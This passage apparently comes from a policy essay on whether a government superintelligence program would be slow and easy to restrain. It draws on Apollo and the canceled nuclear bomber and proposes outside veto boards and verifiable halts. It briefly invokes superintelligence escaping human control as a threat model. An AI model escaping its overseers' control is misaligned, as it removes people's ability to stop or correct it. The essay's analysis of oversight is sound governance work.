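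One unfinished year is too little evidence to conclude that Congress can't restrain the military. Congress hasn't banned companies from building superintelligence either. But states have made frontier developers publish safety frameworks, which they can't require of the Pentagon.

### When each claim is true

Slow government programs were often ones that leaders cared little about, which also made them easy to cancel. Kennedy could give up the nuclear-powered bomber because the country had missiles and few people outside the program would miss it. He couldn't easily have given up Apollo while the Soviets were still trying to reach the moon. In 1970, with that race won, NASA canceled the last three planned landings. If a government treated superintelligence as a race, its program would probably be both fast and hard to stop, and unlike NASA, the government might not have a chance to stop after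 winning.

A government program is most likely to be slow if officials have to start it in peacetime, with their own staff and without a frontier developer's model weights. An early ban that covered contractors could create these conditions. If officials instead took over a company that had nearly succeeded, the program would keep most of the company's speed.

A government program is most likely to be easier to restrain if its leaders believe that superintelligence would escape their control, if someone outside the chain of command can block a training run, and if rivals can verify a halt. Stigma could help with the first condition by making officials take the danger seriously, but it does nothing for the other two unless campaigners also win laws and inspections. A government takeover during a confrontation with China would be the worst case, because the project would start with a working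 system and an urgent military purpose, and nobody would have had time to set up a board with the power to refuse.
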